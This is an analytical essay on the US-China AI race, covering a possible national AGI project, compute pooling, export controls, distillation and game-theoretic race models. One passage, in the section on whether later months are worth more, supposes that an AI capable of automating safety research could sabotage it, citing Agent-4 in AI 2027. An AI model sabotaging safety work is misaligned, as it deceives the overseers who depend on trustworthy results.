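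More than half of the world's AI chips were used for other things, such as running smaller companies' models or choosing what people see on social media. A government could try to acquire these too. All the AI chips in operation worldwide came to about nine times OpenAI's stock, and acquiring them all would equal 1.6 years of compute growth, or about eleven months of progress. This is an upper limit, because many of the chips are abroad and no American project could get them all.

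The gain from merging also shrinks as the market concentrates. Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their combined share would rise from about a fifth to about 80% within five years. If each then had 40%, pooling every chip in the world would give either company only 2.5 times as much compute, equal to eight months of growth at the earlier rate of quadrupling each year.

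It would also be difficult to use the pooled chips for a single training run. OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia chips, Google on its own TPUs, and Anthropic on a mixture, of which Amazon's Trainium2 chips may make up about half. Each family needs different software, so a run across all of them would probably waste some of their computing power. Many of the chips also earn money by serving customers. If the project switched them to training, it would cut off the revenue that leads investors to pay for the next data centre, and the government would have to provide that money too.

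Besides merging the companies, the government could get the project supplies ahead of other buyers. The Manhattan Project had the top wartime priority rating, AAA, which forced suppliers to serve it first, and Berg and Ho expect a modern project to use the Defense Production Act the same way. The government invoked that law more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Priority orders help the project by taking chips, turbines and transformers away from other buyers, but they don't increase production, at least at first. Chips are already so scarce that rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of a project's demand on prices.

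If the project took enough of the supply, nobody else could train a frontier model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this as a de facto ban on frontier training outside the project, which the government could bring about without nationalising any company. Such a project might move faster than any one company does today while the rest of the American industry slowed or stopped.

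The government may be able to increase total computing power most by speeding up access to electricity and building permits. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because of delays in what it called "third party capacity deliveries", so even a company with money to spend can't always get data centres on time. The government could shorten such delays by approving sites quickly or requisitioning power, without taking over any laboratory. Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre approvals was a step towards faster approval. The Genesis Mission does not move the companies' chips.

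### What could cancel the gain

Berg and Ho mention one bottleneck that neither chips nor money can remove. Before a very large training run, engineers do a series of smaller ones to learn which settings work at scale and what is likely to go wrong. They need the results of each run to plan the next. Berg and Ho think this may be partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer, and much more human effort, than expected. A project aiming for a 500-fold increase in under three years would have to cut some of these steps or risk losing months of computing to a failed run.

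The supply of chips could also collapse. The government is most likely to launch a crash programme in a crisis, perhaps a war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Nvidia might then be unable to deliver. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note on merging the companies, adds that the merger might provoke China into blockading the island. The project would keep the chips already installed in the United States, so pooling them would still give it a one-off jump in compute. But if no more chips arrived, its compute would stop growing at about the level the leading company would have reached after another eleven months of ordinary growth.

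The government's own slowness could also delay a project. Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, since fewer teams would be trying different ideas. Even Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted". In 1941 American officials spent months ignoring a British report that an atomic bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December, about nine months after the British had reached that conclusion. A similar delay would cancel most of the eleven months of compute gained by merging the laboratories.

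The project could also lose staff, because Aschenbrenner wants its core researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and some would presumably resign instead. Nobody knows how much this would slow the work. If, for example, bureaucracy and lost staff cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to twofold, then after three years the project's algorithms would be 3.4 times less efficient than they would otherwise have been. That would cancel the whole benefit of pooling the five laboratories' chips.

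All of this assumes the project tries to go as fast as it can, which it might not. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a US national project would accelerate its own AI development, but says that if the project decided its work was too dangerous, it could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt.

### Whether there will be a project at all

Aschenbrenner treats the project as inevitable and says the open question is when it will start. If he is right, the project will speed up AI regardless of what anyone advocates. Forethought considers three reasons to think the project is inevitable and finds none convincing.

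As training runs become more expensive, fewer organisations can afford them. Forethought agrees that the number will fall but doubts that it will fall to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. American antitrust law also discourages monopolies. Companies are raising enough from investors that cost does not seem to have forced them to merge yet, though October's stock market losses are a warning that this funding may not last.

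The first developer to automate AI research may pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Forethought takes this danger seriously and thinks governments could prevent it. For example, they could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute.

The last reason is national security. Forethought expects the government to become heavily involved in AGI, but governments have other ways to do so, such as defence contracts and public-private partnerships. Aschenbrenner's own comparison with Boeing allows for this, since the Pentagon also buys from Boeing's competitors. If it dealt with the AI companies in the same way, each would keep its own chips, and the one-year gain that Berg and Ho expect from pooling them would not happen.

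## Which ways of gaining a lead bring dangerous AI closer

The leading country can lengthen its lead by speeding up its own AI development or by using denial measures against its rival, and politicians tend to describe both as winning the race. But only speeding up brings forward the date when somebody first builds a dangerous system.

The table sorts five common proposals by their likely effects on each country's date.

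| Measure | Leader's date | Rival's date |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for chips, power and data centres | Earlier | Earlier if the rival copies the results or matches the spending |
| Merging the laboratories' computing power | Probably earlier | Earlier if the rival merges its own laboratories or steals more |
| Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment | Slightly earlier while chips are scarce | Later at first, perhaps earlier once the rival makes its own chips |
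| Security against theft | Slightly later | Later |
| Limits on distillation (training on a rival's model outputs) | Little change | Later |

Export controls speed the leader up a little because a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China is available to an American buyer. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander repeats a comparison between selling chips to China and selling Saturn V rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race, which would have left the United States with fewer rockets. Security measures slow the leader somewhat because researchers have to work under more restrictions.

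### Why going faster adds no time

The following calculation is only illustrative. Let S be the date when the leader could have dangerous AI, and R the date when the rival could. The leader can wait until R and still be first, so its lead is R − S.

Now suppose that a government programme brings S forward by a years. It may also bring R forward, by b years, because the rival copies the leader's methods, steals its models, or takes alarm and spends more. The new lead is:

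(R − b) − (S − a) = (R − S) + (a − b)

The lead grows whenever a, the time by which the leader speeds itself up, is larger than b, the time by which the rival speeds up in response. But if the rival was originally due to arrive at date R, the leader can now wait only until R − b and still be first. That deadline does not depend on a, so the leader gains no calendar time by speeding up, and the rival's reaction moves the deadline earlier by b.

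| | Without the programme | With the programme (a = 2, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader could have dangerous AI | 2029 | 2027 |
| Rival could have dangerous AI | 2030 | 2029 |
| Lead | 1 year | 2 years |
| Last date the leader can wait and stay first | 2030 | 2029 |

The programme doubles the lead but gives the world one year less to prepare. A denial measure that delayed the rival by a year would also produce a two-year lead, while allowing the leader to wait until 2031.

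### Whether later months are worth more

Advocates of speed reasonably reply that a month of safety work may achieve more with stronger models, because researchers could study the dangerous system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. The AI2040 roadmap also relies on this argument. Forethought places the crucial period between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens human control and work on safety and governance is especially valuable.

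In the same example, suppose a year with the dangerous model is worth w ordinary years of preparation. Counting from 2026, the leader would have three ordinary years and one year with the model without the programme, for a total of 3 + w. With the programme, it would have one ordinary year and two with the model, for a total of 1 + 2w. The programme therefore increases the total only if w is more than 2.

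In general, w has to exceed a / (a − b). If the rival doesn't react, b is zero and the later time needs to be only slightly more valuable. If a is two years and b is a year and a half, w has to exceed 4. If b equals a, the lead hasn't grown and no value of w is high enough. The rival's reaction matters especially when the speedup is small. If merging the American laboratories gained six months and China responded by arriving five months sooner, a month with the strong model would have to be worth more than six ordinary months.

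A value that high is possible, but it depends on how the leader behaves. If the leader uses the extra time to build still stronger models, as companies usually have, the time adds little safety. Forethought warns that a project whose purpose was to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a larger lead.

The models would also have to be safe enough to help. A system that can automate safety research might be able to sabotage it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, and researchers would then spend much of the pause working out which results to trust. A lack of access to strong models would also have to be what was holding safety work back. Some preparation takes time however capable the models are, such as passing laws and getting governments that distrust each other to agree on inspections. In the example, the programme gives up one year of such preparation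 in return for one extra year with the model.

### How closely China follows

All of this depends on b, which nobody has measured directly. The lag between American and Chinese models offers some evidence. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap narrowed around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 and then widened again, according to Mint's *A year after the DeepSeek crash* (2026).

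If Chinese models improved because American ones did, the lag would stay within limits like these, and b would be nearly as large as a. But the lag would also stay about the same if the two countries improved independently at similar rates.

Alexander estimated in 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he considered worth a lead of one to two years. Chinese models are closer than that, so something other than computing power must have narrowed the gap. Alexander thinks each country quickly picks up or steals most of the other's advances, and he sees no strong evidence that Chinese developers use computing power more efficiently. But Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* notes that DeepSeek and others have trained powerful models with a fraction of their American rivals' computing power. If Alexander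 is right, faster American progress would speed China up too, but it would do so much less if Chinese developers are closing the gap with their own ideas.

Distillation is the best-documented way for American progress to reach Chinese models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that account is accurate, an American release was helping a Chinese competitor by the next day.

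Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check most of the account data behind its accusation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how many months the copying saved. Tom's Hardware estimates that chip restrictions and better defences against distillation could together widen a gap of three to six months to as much as nine months.

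Distillation also requires access to the leader's models, so a secret government project that released nothing would give away less through it than companies that sell their best models to the public. However, the project's existence might alarm China more.

Chinese and Western researchers learn from each other's published work. DeepSeek has published methods for making AI development more efficient, and Western researchers have adopted some of them, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can't beat America without better chips*. Chinese laboratories also release many models whose weights anyone can download. So Chinese progress also helps American laboratories reach dangerous AI sooner, though probably by less than American progress helps Chinese ones, since American models are ahead.

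Alarm is harder to estimate because the event that would cause it hasn't happened. Mateusz, a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis, argued in 2025 that an American crash programme might set off the race it was meant to win. He found that the Chinese Communist Party had not clearly said whether it would pursue AI capable of world domination, and that it seemed mostly interested in particular applications. As a precedent, he cited the Soviet Union, which built a nuclear arsenal after the United States showed what the bomb could do.

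Alexander likewise thinks that the Chinese government doesn't really believe in superintelligence. He describes its strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models one or two years behind and putting them to use sooner in factories, robots and weapons. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to his essay, argues that the government's view is too unstable to rely on, because the Communist Party has often redirected capital quickly when it saw a strategic opportunity. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, already says he believes in superintelligence.

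The two views are compatible, because the alarm part of b could be small today and rise sharply if Washington launched an AGI megaproject. China would have room to respond. Mint reports a UBS estimate that the country's internet leaders made capital investments of about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent.

The Chinese government does not seem to have been rushing to build AGI in 2026. In December 2025, Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the Blackwell series. But Chinese officials urged companies to use domestic chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. If the government had thought a few months would decide the future, it would probably have let the chips in.

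### Whether export controls slow China or spur its chip industry

The same fear of provoking China applies to denial measures. Controls that keep American chips from Chinese companies also give them a reason to build a domestic industry. Once that industry can supply them, Washington will no longer be able to hold them back by withholding chips.

The evidence that controls slow China in the short run is strong. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years was at most 20%. He told a Beijing conference that American companies used huge amounts of computing power for new research, while his company used most of its computing power to serve customers.

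The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is an even clearer test. It requires overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences to buy advanced chips, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Two days after the rule came out, Tencent's president told investors that it could slow development of a future Hunyuan model and that "it sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans.

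By a rough calculation, if a country's computing power normally grows fourfold a year, losing a quarter of it sets the country back about two and a half months, and losing the smuggled fifth as well sets it back about five. The effect on future growth may be larger. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power that Chinese firms could use abroad to rise from the equivalent of one million H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

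Chinese companies can't easily replace this with domestic chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to The Straits Times. CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type of memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of its output is usable. In the projection that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output of computing power drops from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

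Other data suggest that the controls are failing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report that the American lead on benchmark scores fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea credits Chinese researchers' growing expertise and their skill in adapting models to domestic hardware. He says the result raises questions about how useful the controls are.

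That 3% comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on it were Chinese. Tom's Hardware found a wider gap on another broad index, from the research firm Artificial Analysis, where the best American model scored 65 in November and the best Chinese model scored 47. The two comparisons use different models and tests, and neither measures the lead in time. Epoch AI's estimates, which are in months, seem more useful. Tom's Hardware cites its estimate of a six- to seven-month gap between two models from the autumn, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

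Opinions in the industry change quickly too. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, said in January that the gap might be widening. By June he was predicting that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model before early 2027.

The argument that controls spur domestic production rests mainly on market share. UBS thinks Chinese manufacturers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI told The Straits Times he saw the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves". But a rising share doesn't necessarily mean much more computing power, because if American chips leave the market, Chinese companies' share goes up even when they produce no more than before.

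It's also hard to tell how much of the growth the controls caused. As Anthropic points out, Beijing launched its "Made in China 2025" strategy and a national chip investment fund years before the controls. The Trump administration's reversal, which allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, was a partial test. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that selling China a good but older chip would slow its push for independence. China then kept the chips out to protect that push. This suggests that Beijing wants its own chip industry whether or not Washington offers to sell, and that relaxing the controls would do little to slow that industry's growth.

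Some supporters of chip exports argue that a very large American lead might move chip independence from about fifth to first among China's national priorities. Alexander dismisses this as an overcomplicated reason to shrink the lead now. He expects China to need until about 2035 to compete seriously on computing power, after which it may well have the advantage. The effect of export controls therefore depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives around 2030, a domestic chip industry will probably come too late to make up for the chips China has lost, and the controls will have moved R later. If it arrives in the late 2030s, any boost the controls gave that industry could have brought R forward.

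Controls can also provoke retaliation. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures to the November rule, and Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* mentions possible limits on rare-earth exports. Such limits would hurt American manufacturers and, if anything, delay the leader, reducing the lead without bringing dangerous AI closer. However, a wider trade conflict would make any agreement on safety harder to reach.

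### One Western project or several

Merging the laboratories would modestly speed up AI development and send a strong signal to China. It is also the proposal most likely to reduce racing at home, which is why Aschenbrenner favours it. Forethought considers both effects.

A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, but Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also encourage safety, because rival companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Some customers will pay for a safer product if they can recognise one.

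Merging American laboratories would pool their computing power, which might lengthen the lead over China and leave more room for caution. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, perhaps more efficiently, and the lead could stay the same or shrink. Forethought's best guess is that the race with China would intensify.

Whether merging AI projects into one would reduce theft is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and probably better government protection, but it would be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought therefore expects a merger to protect models better against less capable thieves than against China.

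Overall, Forethought thinks centralisation is probably harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power in one organisation close to the government and make a coup easier. It holds this view loosely, and says that anyone very confident that a merger would be good "shouldn't be". This view also reflects its estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put the chance at 50% would care more about ending the domestic race, but would also have more to fear from a faster Chinese programme.

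Forethought suggests that American companies could instead need a central body's approval before trying to train a significantly more capable model. This would restrain the companies without pooling their chips, so *a* in the calculation above would be zero or negative. China would have less reason for alarm, because the United States would have slowed itself down.

### What safety rules cost the lead

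Opponents of regulation often argue that safety rules would let China catch up. Alexander tried to estimate the size of this effect for the bills discussed in 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills would mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

He estimates the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumes that similar work would cost a company $25 million to do itself. He guesses that training OpenAI's next major model would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise that figure to about 1%. He adds another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits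 and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, losing 2% of it would mean a delay of only about five days, and losing even 10% would mean a delay of less than a month.

Decisions about chip exports matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large legal sales of advanced chips to China could reduce that to about 1.7 times as much. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a tenfold advantage is a lead of about 20 months, and a 1.7-fold advantage is a lead of less than five. Alexander complains that some of the people who most loudly oppose safety rules because of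 China, such as David Sacks, have also supported selling chips to China.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of these figures but argues that a share of the budget is the wrong measure, because extra approvals slow everyone down, including people who never work on compliance. For example, it argues that Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 people and makes up 2.5% of the staff, reduces the company's output by much more than 2.5%. If AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, delays of weeks would matter more than the money spent. The essay also predicts that modest rules will grow, as financial regulation did after 2008.

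The objection is reasonable, but it includes no estimate of the delay, which depends on the rule. A company that has to wait 30 days before releasing a model can keep using it for research while it waits, so it loses sales but much less than 30 days of its technical lead. A rule that stopped training for six months would shorten the lead by close to six months, unless China stopped too. Alexander's figure doesn't cover such a pause, and he notes that most people who ask for one want it to be international.

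Some safety rules could even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and Alexander thinks that defences against theft by a hostile AI would also work against Chinese spies. According to the reply to his essay, the requirement probably adds little, since companies already have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to guard their weights. Chip tracking is a stronger example. Safety researchers want it so that inspectors could one day verify an international pause, and it would make chip smuggling harder in the meantime. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, according to Hindustan Times.

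## How rivalry changes the effort put into safety

A country that is ahead can safely take a six-month pause only if its rival doesn't use those months to overtake it. Whether the rival tries depends on how much it minds losing and how much risk it would have to take to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this choice. It was first a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016.

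In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's own s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

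In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

### The ratio of lead to enmity

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has two options:

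- If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ, so its expected payoff is s − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up.

The runner-up is indifferent when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s = Δ/e. If the leader took more precautions than that, the runner-up would do better by overtaking. The leader's safety level can therefore be as high as its lead divided by enmity, or complete safety if that ratio is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that at this point the runner-up's gain from winning doesn't make up for the extra risk.

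With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.5 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth the same to the runner-up (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

If the leader extends its lead to 0.3 but raises enmity to 0.9 in doing so, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.33. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, even though the lead has grown by half. The lead would have to reach 0.45 to restore the original safety level.

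Advocates of a lead rely on the numerator of this ratio, the size of the lead (Δ). Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of two years instead of two months would allow more caution. Critics rely on the denominator, enmity, when they warn that an American crash programme would alarm China. Both claims are consistent with the model, in which the effect on safety depends on which quantity grows by the larger proportion. If the lead doubles, safety improves unless enmity at least doubles too.

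Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that every team has the same enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity affects the result. If the United States is ahead, its safety in the model depends on how much Chinese leaders fear an American victory, not on American fear of a Chinese one. The offer of non-interference and shared benefits that Aschenbrenner proposes would lower Chinese leaders' fear, but his prediction that the winner will be able to defeat any rival would raise it if they believed him. Amodei's entente strategy mixes rewards and threats, so it could do either. Export controls lengthen the lead but may also increase enmity.

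Enmity also depends on how bad each side thinks a disaster would be, because e measures the harm of losing the race as a share of the harm of disaster. If a government puts the harm of losing the race at 1 and the harm of loss of control at 10, its enmity is only 0.1, however much it dislikes its rival. Convincing the runner-up that loss of control is a serious danger therefore lowers enmity, as improving relations would.

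In the model, a lead of 0.2 means that the runner-up could close the gap by dropping a fifth of all possible precautions. The lead can be converted to months if we know how long complete precautions would take. The leader can then delay for up to its lead time divided by enmity without giving the rival a reason to overtake. If Aschenbrenner's six-month delay counts as complete precautions, a leader two months ahead could delay for two months if enmity were 1, and four months if it were 0.5. In the second case the rival could overtake during the delay, but only by dropping so many precautions that it would do no better than by letting the leader win. A leader two years ahead could delay for the full six months at any enmity the model allows.

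*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. In Armstrong's model, a risk that high doesn't require extreme hostility, because the leader accepts a risk above 10% whenever its lead is less than nine-tenths of the runner-up's enmity.

### What teams know about each other

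Armstrong and colleagues also compare races that differ in how much teams know about capability. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
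| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

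The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge, which seems to favour Aschenbrenner's national project. But a merger that alarmed the remaining rival could lose most of the benefit. If every team knows every team's capability, going from five teams to two while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 reduces the risk only from 45% to 42%.

Not knowing who is ahead makes teams careful, because a team that cuts its precautions adds to the danger without knowing whether the cut will change who wins. A runner-up that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much to cut to overtake the leader, and the leader has to cut as well to stay ahead. Knowing the gap makes the race safer when the gap is large. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the leader is far enough ahead to take complete precautions in a quarter of races. In the rest, it takes fewer precautions than it would have without knowing the gap.

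In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), a race is less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. In Armstrong's model the smallest advantage settles the race, which may be why public information looks so dangerous there. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could settle everything. If he is right, the United States and China are in the kind of race where learning that they are close is most dangerous.

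According to Trager and his co-authors, a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. An inflated estimate of Chinese progress could therefore make American developers less careful, even if China were far behind.

### When the laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model, the race happens all at once, so nobody can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period a state has a fixed chance of reaching the next. A state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, it can deploy without risk.

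According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable and highly hostile lagging state cuts corners on safety to win while it still can. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better, which lowers the risk to both states. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the lagging state causes a disaster.

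A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why its capability matters. Suppose the leader will certainly win in the next period, so if the laggard waits, it loses, which costs it e. If it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which would cost it 1, a 40% chance of winning, and a 50% chance of losing anyway. The gamble is worth taking if e is above 0.2. If a less capable laggard has only a 5% chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, e has to be above about 0.67.

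A larger lead lowers risk if it leaves the laggard with little chance of winning, but it can raise risk if the laggard still has a realistic chance and badly wants to stop the leader. Chinese companies are probably close enough behind to gamble, but the Chinese government doesn't yet seem to see losing the race as a catastrophe. An American crash programme might convince it that losing would be catastrophic while still leaving China a realistic chance of winning, which is the most dangerous combination in the model.

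Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version a state can build has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and both deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Research that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall risk of disaster, though much larger improvements would reduce it. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in this model.

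The leader might also offer the laggard a deal not to gamble. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China once an American victory is certain. But when the rewards for coming first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides falls within certain sizes, so waiting for the largest possible lead may not be the best way to get a deal.

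### Models in which states or companies can pause

Two models from 2026 look directly at slowing down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have two states each choose either to race to superintelligence or to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the size of the gap, the value of winning and the cost of losing control, the model produces one of four results:

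- Both states pause, because both think the cost of losing control is extremely high.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other, which is the situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader will probably win anyway and the laggard sees a small chance to overtake.

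The last result is a problem for advocates of a lead. The leader gives up speed for safety, as they hope, but the laggard sees the slowdown as a chance to catch up. The leader's caution benefits the world only if the leader still wins.

Roussel and colleagues find a near tie especially dangerous, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a tie can be safer than a gap. The results differ mostly because the models give states different options. Racing always carries a 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' 2026 model, whereas a laggard that catches up in the earlier model has a safer way to compete. A close race between the United States and China would therefore be less dangerous if both knew how to build strong systems safely, but at present neither does.

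Their paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A pause does not look easy in their model, and the authors admit that there currently seems to be little room for one, though they think that room is growing as more people come to fear loss of control.

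*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, more slowly than AI does when a company races. A disaster can happen only when the best AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and the risk then depends on the size of the gap. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, and a disaster ends both companies' profits.

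Whether the companies race depends on the level of risk. In one of the paper's examples, both race if the risk, averaged in a particular way over the course of a race, is below 0.5 on the paper's scale. Above 1.0, it is no longer stable for both to race permanently, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. Between 0.5 and 1.0, either racing or pacing can be stable. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds.

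In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh set the risk at 0.9 and start one company slightly ahead. If the leader expects its rival to slow down after catching up, it slows down and gives up its whole lead, and both companies stay safe from then on. If it has the same lead but expects the rival to race whatever happens, it races too, because slowing down until the rival draws level and then racing again would earn it about 1.5% less than racing from the start.

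A pause is also harder to sustain if the companies can hide what they have built. In another version of the model, each company learns about its rival's progress only after a delay. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile, because a company can build a large lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, ignorance was the safest condition. The two results are compatible, because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to judge how much they need to cut those precautions. In the newer model, a company can use information to punish a rival that breaks the pause. A government that wants an agreement to hold therefore needs to know what its rival is building.

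Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a government's aims are harder to describe than a company's profits, and a country can steal or sabotage its rival's work.

### What players did in 43 games

Role-play lets people try moves that these equations leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to advanced AI, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

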